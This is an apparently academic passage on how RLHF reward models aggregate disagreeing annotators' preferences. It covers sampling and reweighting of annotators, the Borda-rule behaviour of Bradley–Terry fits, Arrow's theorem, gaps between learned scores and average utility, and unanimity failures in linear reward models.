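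Weights can also differ from prompt to prompt. If women and non-binary people are more likely to start conversations about gender, they supply a larger share of the labels on that topic than on others. A pool of annotators can therefore match the census overall but over-represent some groups on the questions where groups differ. Halpern and colleagues write that a reward model must generalise from sampled annotators to users, and also to new prompts and new responses. The topics in PRISM suggest that generalising to new users is hard to separate from generalising to new prompts.

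### Reweighting to a target population

Survey researchers correct a lopsided sample by weighting the answers. Each answer's weight is its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the sample. To give the groups in the example equal weight, each label from the larger group counts 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each from the smaller group counts 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. Here 1,000 labels provide about as much information as 840 evenly weighted ones, and the loss grows quickly when a group's share of the sample is much smaller than its share of the target population.

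Reweighting also assumes that the group members in the pool resemble those outside it. Recruitment for Community Alignment shows how easily that assumption can fail. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to recruit annotators who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, so every annotator had to know some English. Among the Indian annotators, 69% were men. The researchers recruited a second wave of annotators and then selected subsets, totaling 2,215 people, that came close to their targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

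In the US, 41.7% of all annotators had at least some graduate education, compared with 41.4% of the balanced subset. The share of right-leaning annotators fell slightly, from 17% to 15%. The researchers warn against treating the balanced subsets as fully representative. Weighting the responses afterwards could not supply the missing views of Brazilians who speak no English.

Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else by drawing samples of PRISM's US participants, letting each sample pick its favourite language model by average rating, and checking how the rest of the population had rated that model. Small samples tended to choose worse models than large ones, and samples of men chose worse models for the population as a whole. However, a sample of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the average American than a representative sample of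 100 did, while leaving non-white participants worse off. These results rank the sampling methods without giving the size of the differences between them. But they show that a developer who checks only the average could conclude that leaving minorities out of the sample was an improvement.

### Which population should count?

All of this assumes that a target population has already been chosen. Zhang, Milli and colleagues targeted current users of generative AI, which is reasonable for a product but gives little say to people who don't use it yet, including many of the older people who struggled with the annotation software. PRISM's designers matched their British and American samples to census data, so those samples include non-users, but they acknowledge that the samples tilt the whole dataset towards two Western countries. Community Alignment has 1,192 annotators in India and 703 in Brazil,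 although India has roughly seven times as many people. Pooling its five countries without adjustment therefore gives each Brazilian about four times the weight of each Indian.

Wojtowicz and colleagues appeal to a theorem from welfare economics by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so it only partly settles how to combine people's preferences.

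Weighting people equally is the natural default, and it gives 0.51 in the example. Weighting groups equally gives each member of the smaller group 2.3 times the influence of a member of the larger one. That is hard to justify for a question about travel, but easier if a and b are two answers to a question about a slur aimed at the smaller group, whose members bear most of the harm and probably know most about it. On Coyne's account of annotators' roles, members of the smaller group act as witnesses in the second case, and a census sample would be the wrong pool to ask.

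Even a well-chosen population may not agree on a winner. Of the 21 models in PRISM, the one most popular with the US sample came first only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside three others drawn at random.

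## Which voting rule does a standard reward model apply?

Once a developer has decided who answers and how much each answer counts, every pair of responses has a win probability. With three or more responses, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all of these probabilities, so the fitted scores are a compromise. This compromise amounts to a voting rule proposed by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda.

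Take n responses to one prompt. The Borda score of a is its average win probability,

B(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a,b)

where b runs over all n responses and a comparison of a with itself counts as a tie, so p(a,a) = ½. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, and the model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Then the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score:

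r(a) > r(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for every kind of hidden context, so the same rule applies whether people disagree because of their tastes, the wording of the question or tiredness.

The link to voting is easiest to see when each annotator has a consistent ranking of all the responses. Under Borda's rule, a voter gives each candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so the favourite of n candidates gets n − 1 points and the last gets none. Each point is a win in a one-to-one comparison, so a candidate's point total equals its number of wins. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* shows that adding up each candidate's margins of victory and defeat also produces the same order.

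### Why the fit follows average win rates

As in the grant example, the slope of the average loss for one pair is the predicted win probability minus the observed one. The score of a affects every pair that contains a, so the total loss changes with r(a) at a rate proportional to

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b)]

where b runs over the other responses. At the minimum this sum must be zero for every response, because otherwise a small change in that response's score would lower the loss. Each response's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average observed win rate. The predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

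To get from matching win rates to a ranking, add the comparison of a with itself, where both the prediction and the observation are ½. Then define

f(t) = (1/n) Σ σ(t − r(c))

with c running over all n responses. This is the average win rate that the model predicts for a response with score t, and the matching condition becomes B(a) = f(r(a)). The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. A response with a higher score must therefore have a higher Borda score, and the reverse.

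The loss has no minimum if one response wins every comparison, because raising that response's score always lowers the loss further. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the scores finite by adding a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)². The penalty adds a multiple of r(a) to f(r(a)) in the matching condition. The added term also increases with r(a), so the ranking still follows the Borda scores.

The argument relies on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's normal curve, the slope of the loss is the prediction error times a factor that grows as the prediction nears 0 or 1, so predicted and observed average win rates need not match exactly and the order can differ from the Borda order. The argument also requires the curve to rise everywhere. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the curve from the data and allows flat stretches, so two responses can have different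 scores but identical predicted win rates. The paper recommends ranking by the Borda count of the predictions instead of by the scores.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to Zermelo's paper on tournaments, published in 1929, and also find it in Bradley and Terry's work and several later papers. All of these papers assume that the win probabilities come from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption the choice of voting rule hardly matters, because the Borda order, the majority order and the order of the true scores are all the same. The theorem describes a way of settling conflicts only when the win probabilities can be anything. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern one. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the modern version to RLHF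 in 2023.

### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

| Pair | Votes | Observed share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 2 of 5 | 40% | 57.6% |
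| Red over green | 5 of 5 | 100% | 82.4% |
| Blue over green | 3 of 5 | 60% | 77.6% |

Red has 2 + 5 = 7 wins, blue has 3 + 3 = 6, and green has 0 + 2 = 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

Solving the matching conditions puts red 0.31 ahead of blue and blue 1.24 ahead of green. These scores give the predictions in the last column, each of which is wrong by 17.6 percentage points. The errors cancel for every colour, so red, for example, wins 70% of its comparisons on average in both the data and the predictions. But the model predicts that red beats blue, while in the data blue beats red.

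Without green, blue beats red by 3 votes to 2, and the fit puts blue ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Red was ahead with green included because red beat green 5–0 and blue beat green only 3–2. Those two extra wins outweighed blue's one-vote lead over red.

### The choice of opponents

In the example, each colour appears equally often. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem more generally, for responses drawn independently from any distribution. The Borda score then weights each opponent by how often it is drawn. If green makes up a share g of the draws,

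B(red) − B(blue) = 0.4g − 0.1(1 − g)

which is positive when g is above one fifth. It makes no difference how red and blue divide the remaining draws. In RLHF a language model usually generates the responses, so a change in how developers sample from it could reverse the order of red and blue without any change in the annotators, their opinions or the question. A batch of near-duplicates of green would have the same effect as a larger g.

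Developers can also choose pairs in ways that no independent drawing would produce. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which applies the theorem to leaderboards of language models, warns that the result may fail when some pairs meet more often than others. Suppose annotators compare a only with a strong response and choose it 50% of the time. They compare b only with a weak response and choose it 60% of the time. If the strong response beats the weak one 90% of the time, the fit puts a ahead of b by ln 9 − ln 1.5, or 1.79, even though a has the lower win rate. The fit corrects for the strength of the opponents, which a simple average of observed wins would not do. This correction is sensible if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but it is a guess about how annotators would judge pairs they never compared.

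### Arrow's theorem and independence

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1950 that a collective ranking of two options should depend only on how each person ranks those two. Under this condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, green should not affect the collective order of red and blue. Arrow's framework keeps the set of options fixed, so showing a violation requires changing green's place in people's rankings instead of removing it. If the two people who prefer red move green from second place to last, blue wins by 8 points to 7, even though no one has changed their order of red and blue.

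Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also satisfy these conditions:

- unanimity, meaning that an option everyone prefers to another ranks above it
- no dictator, meaning that no single person's preferences always decide the result
- independence of irrelevant alternatives

Maskin (2025) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that almost every voting rule in use satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so independence is usually the one that fails. Borda also fails only independence. It satisfies unanimity because, if everyone prefers a to b, each voter gives a at least one more point than b, though a reward model whose responses share parameters can violate unanimity. Taking a majority vote on each pair satisfies independence but can produce a cycle instead of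 a ranking, as with the three rotating rankings.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a system while treating all annotators equally. If that means equal treatment is impossible, it goes too far, because Borda and many other rules treat all annotators equally. The theorem does imply that each of these rules lacks some attractive property and that somebody has to choose which one to give up. This weaker conclusion is enough to support Mishra's practical proposal that developers disclose their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model. For a standard reward model, naming Borda as the rule would not be enough, since the result also depends on how the developer sampled the responses and the pairs.

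### The case for Borda

Maskin argues that independence is too strict. Its main justification is that it stops spoilers, candidates who change the winner by splitting another candidate's support. He illustrates this with an invented version of the 2016 Republican primary, in which Trump is the first choice of 40% of voters, Kasich of 35% and Rubio of 25%. Rubio's supporters prefer Kasich to Trump, so 60% of all voters prefer Kasich, but Trump wins if only first choices count. Trump's supporters rank Kasich second and Kasich's rank Trump second, so Kasich wins the Borda count with 135 points per 100 voters, against 115 for Trump and 50 for Rubio. Green differs from Rubio because nobody ranks it first, so it takes no first-choice votes from blue.

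We may also be able to infer how strongly people feel from where they rank green. The two people who favour red rank green between red and blue, while the three who favour blue rank red and blue next to each other. If we know nothing else about their utilities, we should expect a larger gap between red and blue when green lies between them. For example, if three utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest is 0.75 on average, the middle one 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. The expected gap between red and blue is then 0.5 for each person who favours red and 0.25 for each who favours blue. Choosing red over blue therefore gives the first group an expected total gain of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second an expected total loss of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. On this evidence, red is the better choice, even though it loses the majority vote.

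Maskin's argument requires only exchangeability, not the uniform distribution. Exchangeability means that before seeing the options, we have no reason to expect higher utilities for one than for another. He proposes a weaker independence condition, under which the collective order of two options may depend on how each person ranks them and on how many options each person places between them. Assuming a continuum of voters, he proves that Borda is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition and several mild ones, such as treating all voters alike and all options alike. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by requiring that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

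A proof like this is persuasive only to the extent that its conditions are. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently and, with five other widely satisfied axioms, arrive at a different method. The theorems show what follows from each version of independence, but not which version a developer should accept.

The inference about intensity also has weaknesses specific to reward models. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for a developer who picks the rule before seeing any responses, but a language model may produce ten near-copies of one answer that rank between red and blue, and Borda would count them as ten signs of a strong preference. With only two responses, none can rank between them, so Borda gives the low-income students' votes no extra weight in the grant example. The inference also assumes honest answers, but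 someone who favours red might rank green above blue just to help red win.

Borda is one of many scoring rules, which award points for each place in a voter's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaled versions of it, Borda is the only scoring rule that can be computed from pairwise win probabilities alone. Consider two annotators with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a. Every pair splits evenly. If their rankings are b, a, c and c, a, b instead, every pair still splits evenly, but b has replaced a as one annotator's first choice. A rule that gives extra points for first place would score these cases differently, but their pairwise data is identical. A developer who wants a scoring rule but collects only anonymous comparisons therefore has to use Borda.

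### The case against Borda

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the colour example is reason enough to reject the rule. They argue that if a majority puts blue first, an aligned model should answer blue. More generally, they want a method that always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one, so they propose maximal lotteries, which have this property.

Borda can override much larger majorities than three in five. Suppose a share s of annotators ranks blue first and red second, while everyone else ranks red first and blue last of n responses. Red gets more points whenever

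s < (n − 1)/n

Blue can lose with nearly two-thirds of the first places when there are three responses, and with nearly 90% when there are ten. With ten, each person who dislikes blue can put it nine points behind red, while each supporter puts it only one point ahead.

A Condorcet winner may not come first under Borda count, but it can't come last. It wins more than half of the votes against every rival, so its Borda score is above one half, the average over all responses. By the same reasoning, a response that loses to every rival by majority vote can't come first.

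Whether overriding a majority is a fault depends on what the votes represent. If annotators have authority to decide, a rule that rejects the first choice of 60% of them needs a strong justification, and the fact that the other 40% ranked something in between is a weak one. If their answers are evidence about what is best for people, Maskin's argument is more relevant, because a small group with a lot at stake can matter more than a large group with a slight preference.

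Critics also say that Borda favours bland answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that a broadly acceptable response can score well, while a distinctive one that people either love or hate scores worse. In a hypothetical example with two daring jokes and one mild one, 45% of annotators like the first daring joke best and the second least, and another 45% have the opposite view. Both groups put the mild joke second. The remaining 10% like the mild joke best and split evenly over the other two. Each daring joke wins 47.5% of its comparisons and the mild joke wins 55%, so Borda chooses the mild joke, even though only 10% of annotators like it best.

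But majority voting would also choose the mild joke, since it beats each daring joke by 55% to 45%. Replacing Borda with majority rule therefore would not reliably prevent blandness, which in this case comes from having to pick one joke for everybody. A safe compromise is a poor goal for comedy, though it may be what people want from an answer about medication.

### From scores to the language model's behaviour

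Rearranging the formula for the optimum of KL-penalised training gives the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one:

new(a)/old(a) = e^(β r(a)) / Z

where Z is the same for every response to the prompt. The ratio rises with the score, so training raises responses relative to the starting model in order of their Borda scores.

The most probable response can still be a different one. Suppose the starting model answers red 10% of the time, blue 60% and green 30%. With the scores from the colour example and β = 1, training has this effect:

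| Colour | Starting probability | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 16.5% | 1.65 |
| Blue | 60% | 73.0% | 1.22 |
| Green | 30% | 10.5% | 0.35 |

Red's probability rises by the largest proportion, but blue remains the most common answer. Red overtakes blue once β passes about 5.9, and its probability approaches 100% as β grows. A strong penalty can therefore obscure the aggregation rule by keeping the answers close to the starting model's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because nobody has aligned the starting model with anyone's preferences.

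They also point out that when preferences form a cycle, as in the three rotating rankings, all the responses have the same Borda score, so ideal training would leave the starting probabilities unchanged. In practice, random variation in training would give one response a slightly higher score. With a large enough β, the language model would then produce that response most of the time, even though the annotators had no collective preference for it.

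DPO produces the same order without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the score gives

r(a) = (1/β) log(new(a)/old(a)) + constant

DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, where the constant cancels because the loss depends only on differences between scores. If the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability and training can set the new probabilities freely, then any set of score differences corresponds to some set of new probabilities. Choosing the best probabilities is therefore equivalent to choosing the best scores. With the same unlimited comparisons and the same β, DPO produces the same probabilities as reward modelling followed by KL-penalised training. In the colour example, DPO would also raise red the most.

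## When does the learned score differ from average utility?

A developer who wants average utility could ask annotators for utilities. Suppose every annotator reports how much each response is worth to them, and the developer fits one score per response by least squares, minimising the average of

(r(a) − u(a,z))²

over responses and hidden contexts. The error for each response is smallest when its score is the mean of the reported numbers. So the fitted score is the average utility, written ū(a), however much the annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this regression as a benchmark for reward models fitted to choices. Developers mostly collect choices anyway because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), people find it far easier to pick a preferred response than to give calibrated scores.

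### When the two orders agree

Let ε(a) = u(a,z) − ū(a), the amount by which a response's utility in one context departs from its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to choices ranks responses by average utility if these deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution. (They also need arbitrarily small differences between two deviations to be possible, which holds for normal and uniform noise.)

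The proof compares Borda scores. Suppose response a has a higher average utility than response b. Their deviations from those averages are independent and have the same distribution, so the difference between the deviations is equally likely to favour either response. Since a has the higher average, it beats b more than half the time. Against any third response c, a is at least as likely to win as b is, again because a has the higher average and the same distribution of deviations. Response a therefore has the higher Borda score, and it also gets the higher fitted score because fitted scores follow the Borda order.

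These conditions fit a single judge who makes random errors better than a crowd with different tastes. Independence means that knowing how much someone likes one response doesn't help predict how much they like another, but a person who dislikes one long answer will probably dislike the next. Identical distributions mean that people disagree equally about every response, but they are likely to disagree more about a joke than about a train time.

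Either condition can fail while the other holds. In the grant example, leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone, while including it is worth 10 to some and −1 to others, so the deviations have different distributions. Independence fails in an invented example with three equally common groups, who value response a at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and response b at 1, 2 and 0, respectively. The deviations for each response are −1, 0 and 1 in some order, so their distributions match. Response a has the higher average, 1.5 against 1, but two of the three groups choose b.

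### A case where the majority is right and the score is wrong

In both of those examples, the majority prefers the response with the lower average utility. But the score can rank responses differently from average utility even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example that has three responses.

| Share of contexts | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
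|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Response a wins 60% of its comparisons with b and 60% of those with c, while b wins 90% of its comparisons with c. Every majority therefore favours the response with the higher average utility. Counting a comparison with itself as half a win, the Borda scores are

B(a) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.57

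B(b) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60

B(c) = (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.33

and b comes first. Solving the matching conditions for the Bradley–Terry fit puts b ahead of a by about 0.15, so the model predicts that b wins 54% of their comparisons when it really wins 40%. If reinforcement learning pushes hard enough on that small lead, the language model will nearly always answer b, which is worth less than half as much on average.

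Response b comes first because it beats c, the worst of the three, more reliably than a does, and that outweighs a's win over b. If c makes up less than a quarter of the responses that the developer samples, a comes first again, even though the average utilities stay the same.

A rule that follows majorities would choose option a here, but it would leave out the grant information in the other example. Neither majorities nor Borda scores reliably track average utility, because both use only the win probabilities.

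### Why no method can recover average utility from pooled choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method could extract average utility from the same data. Their proof uses two populations that value a at 0.

| Population | Half value b at | The other half value b at | Average utility of b | Share choosing b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to gain | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Mostly to lose | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

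A method that uses only pooled choices gets the same data from both populations, so it must give the same ranking for both. Putting b first is wrong for the population with more to lose, and not putting it first is wrong for the population with more to gain. Randomising doesn't help, because a method that puts b first with probability q is right with probability q for the population with more to gain and 1 − q for the other.

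As in the grant example, the Bradley–Terry model fits the single pair perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal a difference between the learned score and average utility. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting minimises the KL divergence between the observed and predicted win probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it is compared. Utilities affect this objective only through the choices they cause.

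If people's choices are noisy, win probabilities partly reflect how strongly they feel, but pooling can lose this information. Suppose a third of people choose b over a 90% of the time and the rest choose it 30% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two groups' utility gaps (b minus a) are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so b's average utility is 0.17 higher than a's. The pooled share choosing b is exactly 50%. Swapping the labels a and b gives a population with the same pooled share in which b's average utility is 0.17 lower.

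Halpern and colleagues note an exception when the chance of choosing b is a straight-line function of the utility gap, say ½ + k × gap. The pooled share would then be ½ + k × average gap, so we could recover average utility from it. But this works only while all gaps are small enough to keep the probability between 0 and 1, and the usual models of choice are curved.

More information from each person can help. Aiyer and Shao study repeated answers to the same comparison in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). One option in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) is to ask how much each person would pay for a response. Without such information, a developer can only limit the worst-case loss in average utility, which researchers measure as distortion.

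### Ranks in place of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive an identity that shows what the Borda score averages instead of utility:

B(a) = average over z of F_z(u(a,z))

Here F_z(x) is the share of responses worth less than x in context z, with ties counting half. It converts a utility into a rank between 0 and 1. The identity holds because the rank of a in a given context is the share of comparisons it wins against all responses, and averaging that share over contexts gives its average win probability.

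In the three-response example, everyone's favourite gets a rank of 0.83, their middle response 0.50 and their least favourite 0.17. Choosing a over b has these effects:

| Share of contexts | Change in utility | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +7 | +0.33 |
| 30% | −3 | −0.67 |
| 10% | −1 | −0.33 |
| Average | +3.2 | −0.03 |

The 60% gain 7 units each, but they rank a and b next to each other, so their gain counts as one step. The 30% lose only 3 units each, but they rank c between b and a, so their loss counts as two steps.

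If everyone's utilities were evenly spaced, with the same gap for each person, the Borda order would match average utility however much they disagreed. In practice, people usually feel strongly about some responses, so the gaps are uneven. Suppose a person's utilities across many responses are roughly normal. Moving from an average response to one that is one standard deviation better raises the rank from 0.50 to 0.84. Moving from two standard deviations above average to three adds the same utility but raises the rank by only 0.02. Differences in utility among very bad responses are compressed in the same way.

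This compression works against low-income students in the grant example, but it can also protect people. Suppose 5% of annotators value a cruel joke about a named person at 30, and the other 95% value it at −1. Compared with a refusal worth 0 to everyone, the joke has an average utility of 0.55, so a system that maximised the average would tell it. But the pooled choices favour the refusal by 95 to 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

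### What the spread of preferences does to the fit

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, approach the problem through an approximation. They divide people into types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model. Let D be the average utility gap between a and b, and V the variance of that gap across types. Expanding the logistic function around D gives

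p(a,b) ≈ σ(D) + ½ σ″(D) V

where σ″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. A standard reward model acts as if the last term were zero. When D is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the win probability down towards 50% and makes the fitted gap too small. When D is negative, the pull is upwards.

Suppose half of people value a at 2 more than c and the other half value them equally, so the gap has mean D = 1 and variance V = 1. If everyone had a gap of 1, a would beat c with probability 73.1%. With the two halves pooled, the true probability is 69.0%, and the approximation gives 68.6%. If the halves instead have gaps of 3 and −1, D is still 1 but V is 4, and the true probability falls to 61.1%. The approximation is then too low, at 54.9%.

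With several responses, this shrinkage can change their order. If everyone values another response, b, at 0.9 more than c, then b beats c 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for a with the wider spread. Response a has the higher average utility and narrowly beats b head to head, but b has the higher Borda score because few people dislike it.

Shirali and colleagues call this tendency mediocrity promotion and illustrate it with summaries. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short both average 1.33 and medium averages 1, yet medium has the highest Borda score. If people chose without noise, medium would win two thirds of its comparisons with each of the others. With the noise the paper assumes, it wins only 50.3%, so training would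 favour the three lengths almost equally. The main problem is then that training fails to promote the two lengths with higher average utility.

The researchers also looked for discrepancies in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer was sampled for comparison could alter the Borda order in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. Average utility doesn't depend on sampling, so for each of those 306 questions, at least one way of sampling must give an order that differs from the order by average utility. In one question, about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, Borda with even sampling ranked the third of four answers first, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility.

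These results show that such reversals don't require carefully chosen numbers, but they are weak evidence about language models. The utilities were estimated from the share of each political group that gave each answer, as if all members of a group had the same utilities. And people were describing their own plans, so answering "not at all likely" didn't benefit them the way a useful response from a language model would.

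A test with chatbot responses suggests that the learned score and average utility often rank responses the same way. Shirali and colleagues relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length responses. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average-utility order on 89.6% of test pairs. In theory, training only on labels that all three types agreed on recovers the average-utility order, but it raised agreement only to 93.9%. Some of the errors therefore probably came from ordinary learning difficulties rather than aggregation. The simulated preferences depended only on length, so they were much simpler than those of real annotators.

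### Is average utility the right standard?

So far we have treated one person's 10 as larger than another person's 3. Choices cannot establish that. Dividing all of a person's utilities by ten changes none of their choices between responses, or even between gambles over responses, but it can change the average. The three-response example comes out differently depending on the scale:

| Scale | a | b | c | Highest |
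|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities as given | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | a |
| Each person's best response at 1 and worst at 0 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.30 | a |
| Utilities of the 60% divided by ten | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.92 | b |
| Ranks | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | b |

Asking people to rate responses from 0 to 100 doesn't put their ratings in a common unit. As *PEBS* (2026) describes, some annotators compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. Someone who uses the whole range influences the average five times as much as someone who stays between 40 and 60, even if they care equally. A developer can rescale everyone to the same range, but this assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so it would erase the difference in stakes in the grant example.

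Noise in people's choices can provide a common unit for their utilities, but only if we assume how noisy each person's choices are. Aiyer and Shao assume that everyone's choices depend on utility gaps with the same known amount of noise, so a person who chooses more consistently must care more. But someone with large gaps and noisy choices behaves exactly like someone with small gaps and careful choices. If annotators differ in reliability, as in the models that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reviews, we can't tell the two apart even with unlimited repeated answers.

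The main argument for averaging is Harsanyi's theorem, whose axioms *The Sign Estimator* (2025) calls widely accepted. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. Rescaling a person's utilities has the same effect as changing their weight, so the theorem doesn't provide a common unit for comparing people's utilities. Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the theorem represent preferences between gambles and need not measure how well off people are. Peter Diamond objected to applying expected-utility axioms to society. If only one of two equally deserving people can receive a benefit, those axioms make a coin toss no better than giving it directly to one of them, although the toss seems fairer.

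Another argument, from Shirali and colleagues, is that adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of their choices, so it shouldn't change the collective order either. Averaging passes this test, but maximising the utility of the worst-off person doesn't. If one response gives Ann 3 and Ben 1, and a second gives both of them 2, this rule ranks the second higher. If we add 5 to both of Ben's utilities, it ranks the first higher, because Ann is now the worst off under both responses and the first gives her more. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums plus a constant pass the test. But their model holds each person's unit of utility fixed. If we could also multiply one person's utilities by a constant, averaging would fail too.

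Even when everyone's utility is measured in a common unit, someone may care how it is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first response. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question.

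Using ranks avoids having to measure each person's unit of utility. Everyone's ranks run over the same steps and average one half, so nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly. But using ranks still compares people, because it treats one step up the list as worth the same to everyone. The size of a step also depends on which other responses are on the list, as with the near-copies ranked between red and blue.

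A rough comparison is often enough to decide between the two standards. In the three-response example, response a has the highest average unless a unit of utility for the 60% is worth less than about a quarter of a unit for everyone else. In the grant example, the stakes for a low-income student need only be more than four times those for a richer student, and few people would doubt that they are when the information decides whether someone can afford college. When choosing between a long and a short summary, nobody has comparable evidence about the stakes, so treating everyone's ranks alike is easier to justify.

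## Does a trained neural reward model still follow that rule?

No developer trains a reward model under all the conditions the Borda theorem assumes. The theorem assumes that annotators have compared every pair of responses as often as it would come up if responses were sampled independently, that each pair has been judged an unlimited number of times, and that the model can set one response's score without affecting any other.

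*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts real preference data with an election, which has a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, who often rank the whole list. In RLHF, the candidates are all possible pairs of a prompt and a response. Each annotator sees only a few of them, few annotators see any given one, and the reward model has to score texts that nobody has judged.

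Many datasets have only two responses per prompt and one judgment of which is better. If each response's score could be set independently, the best fit to such data would reproduce every recorded judgment but give no guidance about any other response. A reward model can score new responses because all its scores depend on the same parameters, so fitting one comparison also changes the scores of many other responses. The proof of the Borda theorem relies on changing one score at a time, which these shared parameters rule out.

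### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

With free scores, the fit always satisfies unanimity. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that it can fail to do so once responses share parameters. They study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a known list of features, the model learns one weight per feature, and the score is the weighted sum

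r(a) = θ₁x₁(a) + θ₂x₂(a) + …

This corresponds to freezing a language model's embedding, its internal representation of a text, and training only a final layer. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum, with their own weights, so the model could have learned any one annotator's ranking exactly.

The paper's counterexample has three responses with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). The paper leaves the split between annotators open, but it works if 60% rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them c, b, a. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of 0, because the best fit to two exactly opposite rankings spaces the responses evenly, and the first feature does that alone.

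The next step adds a near-copy of each response. The proof works if the copies are close enough to the originals, and shifts of 0.1 or less are small enough here.

| Response | Features | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 1 | 6 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 2 | 5 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.29 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 5 | 1 | −0.02 |
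| c | (0, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Both groups rank c′ above c, but the fitted model ranks c above c′. Its weights are now about 0.22 and 0.09, and it would rank c′ higher only if the second weight were more than twice the first. The majority could have such weights, for instance 1 and 4. The minority, with weights of −1 and 0, also prefers c′ because it has less of the first feature. The two groups disagree about the other 14 pairs, and the best compromise on those pairs has a positive weight on the first feature and a small one on the second. Because c and c′ are so similar, ranking them in the wrong order adds only 0.009 to the loss on that pair, compared with a tie. Changing the weights to correct the order would add more than that to the loss on the other pairs.

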